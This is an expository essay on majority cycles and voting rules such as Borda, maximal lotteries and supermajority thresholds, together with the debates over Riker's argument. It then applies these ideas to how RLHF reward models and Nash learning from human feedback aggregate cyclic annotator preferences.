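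In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) propose *supermajority efficiency*, the principle that a ranking should overrule smaller majorities rather than larger ones. To compare two rankings, we count the majorities of at least 51 votes that each ranking overrules, then those of at least 52, and so on. A ranking is inefficient if another overrules fewer majorities in at least one of these counts and more in none. In the hundred-voter example, x, y, z overrules a majority of 60, whereas y, z, x and z, x, y each overrule one of 70, so x, y, z is the only efficient ranking of the three in the Condorcet set.

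With four or more options, the principle may not decide. A group may have to overrule either one majority with a lead of 40 votes or two with leads of 30 each. The first choice overrules fewer majorities, but the second overrules only smaller ones. Slater's rule minimises the number of overruled majorities, so it overrules the one with a lead of 40. Kemeny's rule minimises the sum of the overruled leads and makes the same choice, because 40 is less than 60. Ranked pairs gives priority to the largest majority, so it keeps that one and overrules the two smaller ones.

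Nehring and Pivato prove that a rule must make such trade-offs by addition if it is supermajority efficient and lets a group decide logically unrelated questions separately. Each such rule assigns a value to every size of majority and chooses the ranking with the highest total. The theorem does not determine these values, so although it excludes many rules, it allows both Kemeny's and a version of ranked pairs with suitable tie-breaking.

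*p-orderings* (2025) places all three in one family, which runs from Slater's rule through Kemeny's to ranked pairs as p increases. We can think of p as the power to which we raise each overruled lead before adding, and the rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total. With a power of 2, the total is 1,600 for overruling the 40-vote lead and 1,800 for overruling the two smaller ones, so the rule overrules the 40-vote lead. With a power of 3, the totals are 64,000 and 54,000, so it overrules the two smaller leads instead. We can't determine from the votes how much a large majority should count against several smaller ones, because that is a judgment about values.

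### The Borda count

With three options, the Borda count gives each voter's first choice two points, the second choice one and the last choice none. Option x gets 110 points, y gets 100 and z gets 90, so x wins again. Each score equals the total votes the option receives in its pairwise contests. For example, x receives 70 votes against y and 40 against z. Borda therefore uses the same pairwise figures as Schulze's rule or ranked pairs, but adds them up without regard to which option won each contest.

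Adding up each option's votes across its pairwise contests ranks the options even when majorities cycle. But a losing option can then change the winner even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 voters rank the options x, y, z and 40 rank them y, z, x. Option y wins by 140 votes to 120, although 60 voters put x first. Without z, x wins by 60 to 40. The other rules in this section don't have this problem, because they choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and it remains the Condorcet winner when its rivals drop out.

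Clones also affect the result. Suppose the hundred-voter example also includes an option w that everyone ranks just below y. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, y now has 200 points, x has 180, z has 120 and w has 100. The supporters of y can therefore win by nominating a slightly worse copy of it, even though the copy has no chance of winning.

Nehring and colleagues say that many people find Borda attractive but that it is plainly not a form of majority rule. Nehring and Pivato illustrate the difference with a group that agrees about everything except where to place one option. Majority voting puts the option at the median of the positions members give it, while Borda puts it roughly at the mean, which a few members with extreme views can shift much more easily. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on whether the group wants to take into account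 how far apart its members are or only which side has more members.

### Maximal lotteries

Another approach is to draw the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. A *maximal lottery* sets these probabilities so that, on average, no more than half the voters prefer any given option to the one drawn. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first suggested such lotteries in 1965, and AI researchers have also proposed them as a training target.

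In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the lead in the contest between the other two. Here y leads z by 40 votes, z leads x by 20 and x leads y by 40, so the probabilities are 40 per cent for x, 20 per cent for y and 40 per cent for z. As a check, the table lists the votes for each option against each possible result of the draw, with an even split when the draw produces that option.

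| Option | Against x (40%) | Against y (20%) | Against z (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| y | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| z | 60 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

No option gets more than 50 votes on average against the lottery, so none beats it. This holds only until the draw. If z is drawn, 70 voters would rather have y, so the group has to treat the result as binding.

A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner a probability of one, and it never selects an option outside the Smith set. It is also less sensitive to losing options. If we remove an option that had no chance of winning, the same lottery is still maximal, because the remaining options still cannot beat it. Removing y from the hundred-voter example does make z the certain winner, but y had a 20 per cent chance of winning. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* shows that maximal lotteries are the only method with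 three properties: a Condorcet winner always wins, clones don't affect the other options' chances, and if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, the combined electorate would too.

The probabilities can respond strangely to changes in the vote. Suppose five voters switch their ranking from y, z, x to x, y, z. The leads are now 50 for x over y, 40 for y over z and 10 for z over x, and the probabilities become 40 per cent for x, 10 per cent for y and 50 per cent for z. The five voters have moved x from last place to first and z from second to last, yet only z gains. This is because y, the one option that beats z, has become weaker against x and so gets a smaller share.

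### Protecting the status quo

All of these rules treat the options alike, but a group may want to keep the status quo unless a large majority supports a change. It can add this requirement to Schulze's rule by first removing every alternative that lacks the required votes against the status quo, and then applying the rule to the options that remain. If any alternative remains, the status quo cannot win, because every remaining alternative beats it.

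Suppose that replacing the status quo takes 67 votes in the hundred-voter example. If x is the status quo, neither y nor z reaches 67 votes against it, so x stays. If y is the status quo, only x reaches 67, so x replaces it. If z is the status quo, x gets just 40 votes against it and only y reaches 67, so the group adopts y, although Schulze's rule would choose x from all three options.

The order of the two steps matters. If the group applied Schulze's rule first and then tested the winner against the status quo, x would win but fail the test, and the group would keep z even though 70 members prefer y to z. Filtering first avoids this, but a second decision could still move the group from y to x, as in the earlier broken chain.

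## What cycles imply for majority rule

### Riker's argument against a popular will

The common defence of a policy, that the majority wanted it, is weak when majorities cycle, because whatever the group chose, some majority preferred something else. William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the idea of a popular will has no clear meaning in such cases, and that democracy needs a different justification.

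By "populism" Riker didn't mean a style of politics. Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* gives his definition, which has two parts: the will of the people ought to be government policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. His argument against this view runs roughly as follows:

1. Populism tells governments to carry out the popular will, and voting has to reveal what that will is.
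2. When majorities cycle, voting reveals no such will.
3. Cycles are common, and nobody can rule one out in a particular case, because a politician may have manipulated the vote without leaving a trace.
4. We therefore cannot treat the results of votes as the will of the people.

Riker wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He preferred what he called liberalism, which requires only that elections let voters remove officials.

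Mackie denies that cycles are common. Ballot records and surveys support him on choices between a few candidates, but they provide little evidence about budgets or tax rates, which have far more possible versions. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, adds that Mackie confuses two meanings of "cycle". A static cycle is a pattern of preferences in which majorities prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c. A dynamic cycle is a series of decisions in which a group adopts a, then b, then c, then a again.

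Mackie cites laboratory committees that reached stable decisions as evidence against the theorems on cycles. But the experimenters had set the payments so that majority preference in the committees would cycle. The stable decisions show that a static cycle (in what majorities prefer) need not produce a dynamic one (in what the committee decides). They do not count against Riker's argument about the popular will, which depends only on static cycles.

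Riker held that manipulation is frequent but impossible to identify, which makes every result meaningless. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a post on the blog Bet On It, argues that he has shown only that manipulation is possible. Historians have a similar problem with documents that might be forged, and they look for signs of forgery instead of rejecting all documents.

Ingham is willing to grant that cycles are frequent, but argues that this would be most damaging to Riker's own alternative. Suppose an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all land on six. Voters can remove officials under this rule, so it meets Riker's requirement. To explain what is wrong with it, we would have to say that officials should respond to what voters want, which is the idea Riker rejected.

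We could instead guarantee any majority the power to remove an official, but this would not ensure control over policy. If every candidate came from one privileged class and they all agreed on policy, voters could replace their officials as often as they liked without changing policy. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can vote down any proposal, so Ingham thinks direct democracy gives people control over policy even if there is no popular will. But that control has limits. In the earlier example of ten voters and eleven options, nine voters approved each change, and the group still ended up with an option that everyone liked less than the first.

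Ingham points out that we don't avoid the problem by saying that a popular will exists only when an overwhelming majority agrees. For each available policy, there may be an overwhelming majority that thinks it a serious mistake compared with some other policy. The 100 people dividing $4,950 are in this position, because whatever division they adopt, 99 of them would gain from replacing it with another.

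### Several defensible answers

Nehring and colleagues argue that the lack of a Condorcet winner does not mean there is no majority view. Their Condorcet set contains every ranking that agrees with the majorities as far as a consistent ranking can.

In the choice between three park designs and a car park, the three designs beat one another in a cycle, but each of them beats the car park, so every ranking in the Condorcet set puts the car park last. A council can therefore defend building any of the three designs, but not the car park, as a choice the majority view allows.

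This reply helps less when the cycle includes more of the options. Nehring and colleagues call a profile globally indeterminate if, for every yes-or-no question before the group, the Condorcet set contains both a view with a yes and a view with a no. The hundred-voter example is globally indeterminate because, for each pair of options, one ranking in its Condorcet set puts the first above the second and another does the reverse. They also find that even a slight inconsistency can make every question indeterminate when a group ranks options, but that the problem is milder when the group selects a committee or allocates resources.

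In the worst case, described by McKelvey's theorem, majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, so all the policies belong to one cycle and the Condorcet set excludes none of them. A defender of majority rule then needs a stricter test, such as rejecting the covered policies described earlier. This usually leaves a fairly small region near the centre of the voters' ideal points, so we could still say that an extreme policy lacks majority support in a meaningful sense. But Riker has a point about any two policies inside that region, since neither has a better claim to be what the people wanted.

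### Fewer failures than other methods

Riker had reasons for doubt besides cycles. One that Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) lists in *Empirical social choice* is that different voting methods can choose different winners from the same preferences. This would matter less if there were a good reason to prefer one method to the others.

*On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, offers such a reason. They say that a method works well if it meets five conditions:

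- It never chooses an option if everybody prefers some available alternative.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- The winner still wins if a losing option drops out.
- It picks a single winner, except when votes split in a few exact proportions, such as a tie.

No voting method meets all five conditions for every possible profile of voters' rankings, so the question is how much those rankings must have in common before each method works well.

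| Method | What must hold for any three options | Most rankings voters may hold, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Every voter puts some option in the same place | 2 |
| Plurality voting | Some option is nobody's first choice | 4 |
| Majority rule | At least one ranking is missing from each circle | 4 |

The condition for majority rule is Sen's value restriction, which is weaker than the condition for plurality voting, although both allow up to four rankings. Suppose 40 of 100 residents want low spending on a library, 25 want moderate spending and 35 want high spending, and those at either extreme rank moderate spending second. Majority rule chooses moderate spending, which beats low by 60 to 40 and high by 65 to 35. Plurality voting chooses low spending, but would choose moderate spending if high spending were no longer an option.

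Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if any voting method works well for a set of permitted rankings, majority rule does too. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that a method works well even when voters may hold all three rankings in a cycle. The voters are divided into ten equal groups, and an option is assumed to win a two-way contest if nine groups prefer it. One group ranks the options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and the remaining eight rank them z, x, y. Nine groups then prefer z to x, and nine prefer x to y. A winner among all three options must still win when another option drops out, so x cannot win because it loses to z, and y cannot win because it loses to x. Therefore z wins, and it must also beat y in a two-way contest, although only eight groups prefer z to y.

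Eight groups are therefore enough to win. If we enlarge the second group and repeat the argument, seven are enough, then six, and finally one. This contradicts the assumption that nine groups always beat one. The opposite assumption, that one group beats nine, leads to a similar contradiction.

The theorem also has a converse. If another method disagrees with majority rule where majority rule works well, then majority rule works well for some set of rankings where the other method doesn't. A two-thirds rule, for example, meets the first four conditions for every profile but often fails to pick a winner.

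This is a strong argument for majority rule, but it compares kinds of preference without accounting for how often each occurs. Supporters of the Borda count can also reject the condition about losing options. And the theorem doesn't determine what a group should do in a cycle. Schulze's rule and the other methods that always elect a Condorcet winner do as well as majority rule by this standard, because they give the same result whenever the permitted rankings exclude cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin also accept that a group amending its constitution might want to favour the status quo, in which case it would reject the condition that all options be treated alike.

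### Voters who look ahead

A cycle makes decisions unstable only if people vote for each change they like without considering what comes next. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, studies more cautious voters, who may prefer b to a but oppose b because they expect a majority to replace it with c, which they like less than a. Rubinstein calls an option stable if every coalition that could replace it includes at least one member who opposes the change for this reason.

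If the list of options is finite and nobody ranks two options equally, at least one option is stable. Let a be an option that loses to as few others as possible, and suppose that b beats it. Then b loses to at least as many options as a does. Since b beats a but can't beat itself, some option c beats b without beating a. The voters who prefer b to a can't all prefer c to a, or c would beat a. At least one of them therefore prefers a to c and has reason to fear a move to b, because c could then replace b. The same argument works for supermajority thresholds.

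In the hundred-voter example, all three options are stable under simple majority rule if voters look ahead, so the group keeps whichever option it already has instead of cycling. If x is in force, 60 voters prefer z. But 30 of them rank the options z, x, y, and they know that a majority prefers y to z. They vote to keep x because adopting z could lead to y, their last choice. The other 30 are too few to replace x. Voters keep y or z for similar reasons.

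Rubinstein acknowledges that a stable option can be worse for everybody than another option. For example, suppose three voters rank five options as follows:

- d, e, b, a, c
- e, c, b, a, d
- c, d, b, a, e

All three voters prefer b to a. But c, d and e each beat b, and each voter likes one of those three less than a, so they all keep a to avoid ending up with something worse. Their caution is hard to defend, because c, d and e also beat a. If everyone is this cautious, b would be stable too, and they could have moved to it safely.

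Rubinstein's voters fear any bad outcome that one further vote could produce, however unlikely. This fear protects them, but more exact foresight can remove that protection. In the model by Ali and colleagues, voters know which round is last and can work out where each vote will lead, yet the agenda setter still gets its preferred policy.

### Losers who can join the next majority

Instability may also have benefits. Pluralists, who see politics as competition among many groups, think democracy is more secure when people divide in different ways on different issues. Miller (1983) observes in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that social choice theorists associate essentially these same preferences with unstable majorities. If majorities shift, a group that loses today can win later by joining some of today's winners, so it has a reason to keep taking part.

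Suppose three parties divide a budget of 90 million by majority vote. If A and B agree to take 45 million each, C can offer B 60 million and keep 30 million. A can then offer C more than 30 million, and so on. No party has to remain the loser, and a party that takes too much gives the others a reason to combine against it.

The political scientist Anthony McGann used this idea to argue that simple majority rule protects minorities better than a higher threshold does. Raising the threshold removes some winning coalitions and creates none, so it can only add to the outcomes that a particular voter cannot overturn, even with the help of others who would also gain from a change. The worst outcome that a voter could be stuck with may therefore get worse, but never better.

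One of his examples has eight legislators in three camps on a plane of policies. Camps A and B have three members each, and camp C has two. With a simple majority of five votes, any two camps can pass a law, so the smallest camp has as much bargaining power as the others. If a law needs six votes, A and B can still pass one together, but C is no longer any use to either of them. If it needs seven, all three camps must agree to change a policy, so any policy inside the triangle formed by the camps stays in force.

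In this argument, voters are protected to the extent that they can undo a bad outcome. A minority that already has what it needs may care more about blocking changes, and a higher threshold makes blocking easier. McGann replies that people choosing a constitution can't know whether future threats will come from new laws or old ones. This reply is plausible for many policies, but less so for a right that a minority will clearly always need, such as the right to vote.

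Shifting majorities cannot protect a minority if the same majority always wins. If 55 voters out of 100 share the same ranking of every option, majority preferences don't cycle, and the other 45 can lose every time. If there is a cycle, no such bloc exists, but majority rule cannot create the cycle. McGann points out that the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark have had simple-majority legislatures with few outside checks and have not been especially unstable. Those countries also have proportional representation and other institutions that help parties share power, so it's hard to tell how much of their stability comes from majority rule.

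### The case for a higher threshold

Riker looked to constitutional limits for protection, as a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) shows, and constitutions usually require a supermajority to amend them. Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* that supermajority rules began as a remedy for a different problem, the difficulty of reaching unanimity. The medieval church expected the electors of a pope to agree through divine inspiration. When they didn't, a supermajority vote let them decide without pretending that nobody disagreed. It allowed for human error and reduced the pressure on dissenters to give in. People have come to see supermajority rules mainly as a restraint on majorities only in the last two centuries or so.

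Schwartzberg lists three modern arguments for supermajority rules, which are that they make institutions stable, encourage broad agreement and protect vulnerable minorities. The stability argument has a simple mathematical basis. Raising the threshold can stop some options from beating others, but it never gives an option a new win, so every undefeated option remains undefeated and others may join it. If the status quo is undefeated, it stays in place.

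Stable laws can help people plan. A company is more likely to build a power station, and a couple can plan a wedding with more confidence, if a small shift in opinion cannot change the law. In May 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. In November, 52.3 per cent of voters approved an amendment that took the right away. A 60 per cent requirement would have blocked the amendment.

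A higher threshold can also stop a temporary or accidental majority, but *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) shows that it matters whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of all members. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 40 vote for a proposal, 20 vote against it and 40 are absent. The proposal has two thirds of the votes cast, so it would pass even under a two-thirds rule, but it would fail under a rule that requires a majority of all members, which is 51. If the worry is that a few members might pass a law while the others are away, counting all members may be better than raising the fraction.

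### The case against it

A supermajority rule protects the status quo, and therefore the people who benefit from it. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, with majorities in 77 of the province's 79 districts. The proposal needed 60 per cent, so the old system stayed even though only 42.3 per cent of voters supported it. The Equal Rights Amendment to the United States Constitution ended three states short of the 38 it needed, and Schwartzberg notes that seven more votes in three state senates would have been enough.

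Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules fail to show equal respect for citizens' judgments. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that they satisfy anonymity, because they treat every voter identically. Both points are correct but incomplete. The British Columbia rule didn't name any voters whose votes should count for more, but at a 60 per cent threshold 40 opponents can offset 60 supporters, so each vote for the old system in effect counted one and a half times as much as a vote for the new one. When people know in advance who benefits from the present arrangements, they also know whose votes will have more weight.

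Supermajority rules are also an unreliable way to protect vulnerable minorities, because any large enough minority can use them. In the United States Senate, opponents of civil rights laws used the filibuster, which a simple majority cannot end, to block protection for a vulnerable minority. Supermajority rules may not preserve good decisions either. In a crisis, nearly everyone may support a hasty law, which the rule then makes hard to repeal. A law's effects can also change while its wording stays the same, as new technology or a new court interpretation gives it consequences that nobody voted for.

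A blocking minority may even defend a policy it dislikes. James Laing and Benjamin Slotznick studied committees of five in which any change needed four votes, so any two members could stop it. Both members of a blocking pair might prefer some small change but fear that it would lead to further changes they didn't want. They would then have reason to keep a policy that nobody much likes. Laing and Slotznick also observed this in an experiment. Such pairs behave like Rubinstein's cautious voters, except that two people are enough to keep the policy in place.

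Supermajority rules are easiest to justify when a wrong change would do much more harm than a wrong refusal to change. Many people think this is true of convicting a defendant. Schwartzberg accepts that a bias against change may be justified in jury decisions and for a limited set of civil and political rights. For other decisions, she prefers majority rule with procedures that give people time to deliberate. These procedures could prevent some hasty decisions without giving a minority a permanent veto, but would do little to stop a majority that remained hostile after careful thought.

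### Why "undecided" does not mean "equally good"

When neither option reaches the supermajority threshold, concluding that the group regards them as equally good can lead to a contradiction, as the earlier example with a unanimity rule showed. This interpretation is therefore a poor reason to think that keeping the present option is fair or harmless. Broken chains have the same problem. In the hundred-voter example with a threshold of 67, x beats y and y beats z. If x and z were equally good, y would have to be both worse than x and, because it beats z, better than x.

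We can also test the interpretation by improving one option. Suppose all 100 voters prefer a cheaper version of x to x itself. If x were exactly as good as z, the cheaper version would be better than z. But if the saving is too small to change anyone's mind about z, 60 voters still prefer z to the cheaper version, and the pair remains undecided.

At this threshold, "undecided" can describe a vote of 50 to 50 or 66 to 34. If the group keeps x, the 40 people who prefer x prevail over the 60 who prefer z. There may be a good reason for this, such as the burden of changing, but the group has to give that reason separately from the votes.

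Mistaking undecided options for equally good ones can bring back the cycle that the higher threshold removed. Suppose the group makes this mistake and lets its chair choose freely between undecided options. Once the group has moved from z to y and then to x, as in the earlier broken chain, the chair can replace x with z, and the group can vote for y again.

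## Reward models and cyclic human preferences

Developers train AI chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. People disagree, so the training has to combine their preferences. The usual method gives every answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle.

### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Its developer can then adjust its behaviour by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version:

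1. People called annotators see a prompt, such as a user's question, with two possible responses, and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each response a score.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r is the score, the chance that somebody prefers response y to response z is

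1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. A reward model that agreed with all three would have to score x above y, y above z, and z above x, which would make x's score higher than itself. Any reward model must therefore contradict at least one of the majorities.

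If the voters in the hundred-voter example are annotators comparing three responses, and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for x, 0 for y and −0.13 for z.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 70% | 53% |
| y over z | 70% | 53% |
| x over z | 40% | 57% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, and they favour x over z even though z wins most of those comparisons. But they match each response's average win rate, which in both columns is 55 per cent for x, 50 per cent for y and 45 per cent for z.

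If the developer has enough data and can set every score freely, the fitted scores always rank responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for annotators who differ in ways the developer can't see. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments.

The average depends on which comparisons the developer collects, a weakness that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If the data contain three times as many comparisons of x with z as of any other pair, z gets the highest score and x the lowest, although nobody's preferences have changed.

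According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems record only the majority's choice for each pair. Each response's score then depends on how many comparisons it wins. In the example, each response wins one, so all three scores are equal and training does not favour any of them.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related result by Xiao and others that training on one annotator's answer per pair always ranks a Condorcet winner first. But the "majority" for each pair is then just that annotator, and the wider population might prefer something else.

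The penalty in the third step limits how much the scores change the language model. In theory, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(s × score), then rescales the results to add up to one. The weaker the penalty, the larger s is. The table assumes that the three responses were equally likely before this training.

| Strength of training (s) | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
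| 1 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Without the penalty, full optimisation gives x every time, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer z to x. Researchers call this loss of variety *preference collapse*.

Adding near-copies of a response can change which response wins. In the earlier voting example, adding a slightly worse copy of y made y the Borda winner instead of x, and the fitted scores would change in the same way. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so this is a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer must decide what counts as close.

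A real reward model also can't set every score freely, because it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and others proved that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

### When scores can match every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, ask when a reward model can represent a group's preferences. Under their undemanding definition, a reward model *captures* those preferences if, for every pair of responses, the one the majority prefers has the higher score. The score gap can be any size, and the scores need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

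Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. We have already seen why a cycle rules it out. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

Even when some set of scores matches every majority preference, standard training may not find it. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and three rank them c, a, b. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and scores in the order c, a, b would match them all. But a wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and c wins 60 per cent, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives a the highest score. A model optimised fully against these scores then produces a every time, although three of the five annotators prefer c.

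A supermajority requirement makes suitable scores easier to find, but those scores may contradict a majority preference. Suppose the developer of the hundred-voter system keeps only judgments that at least 67 annotators share. The remaining judgments are x over y and y over z, which a reward model can match by scoring x highest and z lowest. In general, some set of scores matches all the supermajority wins whenever those wins contain no cycle. But here the scores must also rank x above z, although 60 annotators prefer z to x. The supermajority vote leaves that pair undecided, but a reward model cannot give x and z equal scores, because y must score below x and above z.

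### How likely a cycle is among many responses

To estimate how often cycles should occur, Liu and colleagues use the *Luce model*, which generates random rankings. Each response has a positive weight, and its chance of being an annotator's first choice is proportional to that weight. The second choice is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If all the weights are equal, this is impartial culture.

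Suppose there are n responses, a fixed number of annotators (at least three), and weights that stay between two fixed limits. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. As responses multiply, a cycle quickly becomes almost certain.

This follows from dividing the responses into separate groups of three. In the Luce model, an annotator's ranking of one group is independent of their ranking of another, so cycles occur independently in each group. With three annotators and equal weights, each group has a 5.6 per cent chance of a cycle. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 43 per cent. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7 per cent.

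Liu and colleagues also show that, even with unequal weights, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely at about the rate Sauermann found for odd numbers of voters under impartial culture. With an even number of annotators, its chance falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from slowly changing factors. The conclusion holds even if one response has a much larger weight than its rivals, provided the limits on the weights stay fixed. It also holds if some annotators have arbitrary rankings, such as one annotator out of five.

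The theorem concerns the majorities of a small panel, which may differ from those of the population the panel is drawn from. Under the Luce model, if two responses have weights of 2 and 1, each annotator has a two-thirds chance of preferring the first. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. So a reward model can perfectly represent the preferences of a population that follows the Luce model.

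The cycles appear because a few annotators are an imperfect sample of that population. If the list of responses is fixed and the responses have different weights, cycles disappear as annotators are added. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the theorem the other way round, as if more annotators made a cycle certain.) A developer who wants to serve the population would have good reason to ignore such a cycle. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both increase.

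The limits on the weights matter too. If the best response has 100 times the weight of the worst, one annotator in 101 still prefers the worst. That is plausible for two competent answers but not for a competent answer and a string of random letters. The first theorem only needs a large supply of responses of similar quality, which a language model can easily produce, because a single cycle is enough. But many of these responses would be paraphrases, and a cycle among paraphrases would do little harm.

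Real annotators may also have more in common than the Luce model allows. For example, if responses differed only in length and each annotator had a favourite length, preferences might be single-peaked, in which case majority preferences could not cycle, however many responses there were.

Liu and colleagues add the practical qualifications that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training before the model collapses to a single response.

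### Training as a game

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that does not score responses individually in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The developer trains a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates what share of people would prefer the first. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences because it makes a separate estimate for each pair.

Training then becomes a game between two players, each a version of the language model. Both answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the estimated share of people who prefer its response. A strategy assigns a probability to each possible response. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

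The table shows how each strategy does in the hundred-voter example against an opponent who always gives the same response.

| Strategy | Against x | Against y | Against z | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 50% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Always y | 30% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Always z | 60% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| x 40%, y 20%, z 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An opponent can exploit any player who always gives the same response, but no opponent can beat the mixture on average. This mixture is the maximal lottery from the earlier section on voting rules, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes such lotteries as the goal of training.

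Like any maximal lottery, the equilibrium always produces the Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is none and no pair is tied, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses from the Smith set. It can leave out part of that set. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them a one-third chance each and never produces the fourth.

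A real language model has too many possible responses for a table like this, so developers have to approach the equilibrium by repeated play. The DeepMind researchers had the model compete against a blend of its current and original versions, and tested the method on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a more stable procedure, proves that the final version of the model approaches the equilibrium, and applies the procedure to language models.

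The preference model's estimates will contain errors. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied which errors matter in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. If the model identifies the majority correctly for every pair, the game still selects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, however wrong the estimated percentages are.

To stay within the Smith set, the estimates for the two orders of a pair must also add up to 100 per cent, so an estimate of 70 per cent for x over y requires one of 30 per cent for y over x. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

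Errors in the percentages also change the mixture. If the estimate for x over y were 90 per cent instead of 70, the probabilities would become about 29 per cent for x, 14 for y and 57 for z, so overstating the support for x over y would make the system less likely to produce x.

### Answering at random

When majority preferences form a cycle, always giving the same response overrules the same majority. Choosing at random from a mixture of responses avoids this, and over many conversations, supporters of each response in the mixture sometimes get what they prefer. The mixture doesn't depend on how often the developer compared each pair, if the estimates are accurate. Adding exact copies of a response makes no difference either, although Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can.

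But each user receives only one answer, and when preferences form a cycle, a majority would have preferred another answer whichever one that is. Two people who ask the same question may also get different advice by chance. This is harmless for a poem but hard to justify for a question about medicine or legal rights. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a view that nothing could be fairer than a maximal lottery, but that the public must be consulted before anybody uses one.

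The mixture doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. In the example, y and z are each the first choice of 30 annotators, yet the mixture produces y 20 per cent of the time and z 40 per cent. If 51 annotators put x first, the game produces x every time and never produces the first choices of the other 49. Random answers therefore help minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner.

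*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their numbers. Changing the payoffs of the Nash game is unlikely to achieve this. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff rule can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen set of probabilities.

Small changes in the population can also have large effects. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses lotteries to choose between AI models. In one dataset a single model beat the others, while in another the lottery gave each of three models a chance of being chosen. A slightly different mix of people could change the lottery even if no majority changed sides.

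A developer could also use several reward models. In the hundred-voter example, three models with weights of 40, 30 and 30 reproduce all the majorities if they rank the responses x, y, z; z, x, y; and y, z, x, respectively. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models to the comparisons in this way. The developer could then show users several answers, or choose the reward model that best suits each user.

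### How strongly people care

Even without a cycle, comparisons can lead training to a poor result, because they contain little information about how much each person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that training could have achieved to the average it does achieve.

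They assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference in utility in place of the difference in score. The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the response they like better. If β is 10, a user who gets 0.1 more utility from the better response chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

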